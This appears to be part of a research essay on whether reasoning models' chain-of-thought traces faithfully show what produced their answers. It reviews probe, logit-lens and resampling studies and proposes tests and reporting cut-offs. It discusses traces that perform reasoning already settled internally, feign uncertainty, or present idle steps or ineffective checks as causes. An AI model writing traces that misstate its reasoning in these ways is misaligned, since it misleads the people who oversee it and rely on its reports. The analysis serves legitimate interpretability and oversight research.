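In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two newer models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal state partway through a trace, and had another model judge, from only the text so far, whether the trace had indicated an answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text indicated it. On the harder GPQA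 questions, the probes and the model reading only the text improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, though a moderate gap remained for GPT-OSS. Stopping the trace once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined traces step by step in nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which turns the hidden state at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3, and compared this with whether the trace had stated the answer yet. The two agreed at 61.9 per cent of steps on average. Their detectors flagged about 168,000 mismatches, 58 per cent of them at steps where the text continued but the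 probability hardly changed.

Li and colleagues tested whether these steps were idle by cutting some traces at such a step and others at a random step. Traces cut at an idle step led to the right answer 7.8 percentage points more often than those cut at a random step. Replacing the text of idle steps barely changed accuracy, while replacing other steps lowered it more. This is good evidence that many of the steps were unnecessary for the answer.

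The 61.9 per cent is less reliable. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the agreement was about 90 per cent for the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters but 19 per cent for the one with 14 billion. Three such similar models are unlikely to differ that much in when they settle on an answer, so the measure may reflect something else. Low agreement also isn't always a fault. A mathematician who sees the result at once and then writes out the proof misleads no one unless she pretends to discover it in the last line.

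### Which steps matter depends on the test

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of finding the important sentences in a trace. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten hard mathematics problems, with one right and one wrong trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

The first method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, 100 times. A sentence counts as important if adding it shifts the answers. Calculations mattered most by this measure. The second method goes back to just before the sentence and has the model write the rest of the trace again, also 100 times. It keeps the runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning and compares their final answers with those from runs that kept the original sentence. By this measure, planning sentences and expressions of doubt mattered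 more than calculations.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which gives 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. In sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal instead, which leads to the right answer, 19. Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13. The forced-answer method doesn't detect this rise, because deciding to do a conversion doesn't yet supply the result.

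Resampling has the opposite weakness. If the model would have done the same calculation another way without a particular sentence, that sentence will seem unimportant, even if it produced the answer in the actual run. A low score may therefore show only that a step was replaceable, and deleting every replaceable step from a trace might remove the whole calculation. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods need more work where several sufficient causes lead to the same result.

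### Whether an idle step is a fault

The second clause of Woodward's 2010 principle required an explanation to convey only information about what the effect depends on. This would exclude idle steps from a trace, but Woodward later dropped the clause. On his revised view, a trace may include extra material, and it goes wrong only if it presents an idle step as a cause.

In the sum example, suppose the model has already computed the total and writes "The total is 95, so yes. As a rough check, 40 + 60 is 100." The estimate had no effect on the answer, and the trace doesn't imply that it did. If the model instead writes "40 + 60 is 100, which is well above 80, so yes," the trace is a misstatement, because a reader would think the estimate produced the answer and would expect a bad estimate to lead to a wrong one.

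Strevens would remove the estimate from the explanation in either case. Barez and colleagues are stricter about traces, since an idle step fails their condition of causal relevance. They therefore require a trace to include more causes than Woodward does, and they allow fewer steps that aren't causes. On a reader-based view, we would weigh what the extra step teaches the reader against the time it takes to read.

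If a model has settled on B but writes "It could be A or B, let me think", the trace misrepresents how certain the model is. Boppana and colleagues found that changes of direction and sudden realisations occurred almost only in traces where the probes also detected large shifts in the expected answer. This suggests that such expressions usually reflect real uncertainty. However, the evidence was inconsistent on whether the words and the shifts occur at the same point within a trace.

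### A check that found no error

Checking is the hardest case. Suppose a model writes out a sum, gets 95, and then checks that 95 − 59 is 36. The check passes, so the model answers yes. If the model had first written 75, the check would have given 16, and the model would have corrected the total. But because the total was right, deleting the check leaves the answer the same, and the check seems as unnecessary as the rough estimate.

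Suppose the first sum leads to a wrong answer in 10 per cent of runs, the check catches 80 per cent of these errors, and it never rejects a correct sum.

| First sum | Share of runs | Answer without the check | Answer with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 90% | right | right |
| wrong, and the check catches it | 8% | wrong | right |
| wrong, and the check misses it | 2% | wrong | wrong |

The check raises accuracy from 90 to 98 per cent, but it changes nothing in the nine runs out of ten where the first sum was right. Most tests of causation would not count the check as a cause of the answer in those runs. It would make a difference only if we introduced an error and so started a process of correction that never took place, and the restriction on backup causes forbids this.

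The check does explain why the model would still have answered correctly if its first sum had gone wrong, and a reader needs to know that when deciding how far to trust the answer. The trace may therefore include the check, as long as it describes it as a check, but the explanation of this yes does not need it to be complete.

Lanham and colleagues planted a mistake in the trace and took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model was ignoring the trace, but a model that noticed and corrected the mistake would also give the same answer. Li and colleagues think their replacement test makes it less likely that the idle steps were useful checks. But they selected steps at which the probability of the correct answer hardly changed, so they probably left out any check that caught an error. Bogdan and colleagues say that they did not formally examine error correction.

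A better test would be to plant errors of several kinds just before the check and count how many the model catches. If it writes "let me verify" and then accepts wrong totals as often as right ones, the check doesn't detect errors, and the trace gives the reader false confidence.

### Choosing the cut-off

The difficulty of measuring small influences sets a lower limit on the cut-off. To distinguish a probability of 0.70 from 0.72, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need to sample about 8,000 answers to each version of the prompt. They need only a handful to distinguish 0.10 from 0.90. With that many samples needed for small differences, nobody can enforce a cut-off of 1 or 2 percentage points for every trace, but researchers could enforce it for a few factors they chose in advance.

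Above that limit, the cut-off should differ between factors, because it depends on how bad it is for the reader to miss a factor compared with the effort of reading about it. If not knowing about a factor that decided the answer is 20 times as bad as that effort, the trace should mention any factor that accounts for more than 1/20, or 5 per cent, of such answers. It could omit the factor that moved the probability from 0.70 to 0.72, which accounts for about 3 per cent. If the factor is an answer key and missing it is 1,000 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 0.1 per cent, and in practice the trace should mention any influence that researchers can detect.

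Researchers could estimate these drawbacks with a version of the simulatability test. They would measure the influence of many factors, singly and in groups, and then write accurate traces with cut-offs of 1, 5, 10 and 20 per cent. Each observer would read one version and predict how the model would answer after various edits to the prompt. If the 5 per cent traces led to better predictions than the 20 per cent ones, the higher cut-off would be omitting something useful. If the 1 per cent traces led to worse predictions than the 5 per cent ones, the extra factors would be distracting readers from the important ones. The researchers should also try traces that give a rough size for each influence, such as "mainly" or "slightly", which might allow a lower cut-off without misleading anyone.

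Developers would then have to publish their cut-offs. Otherwise, when a trace doesn't mention a factor, readers can't tell whether the factor had no influence or an influence below the cut-off.
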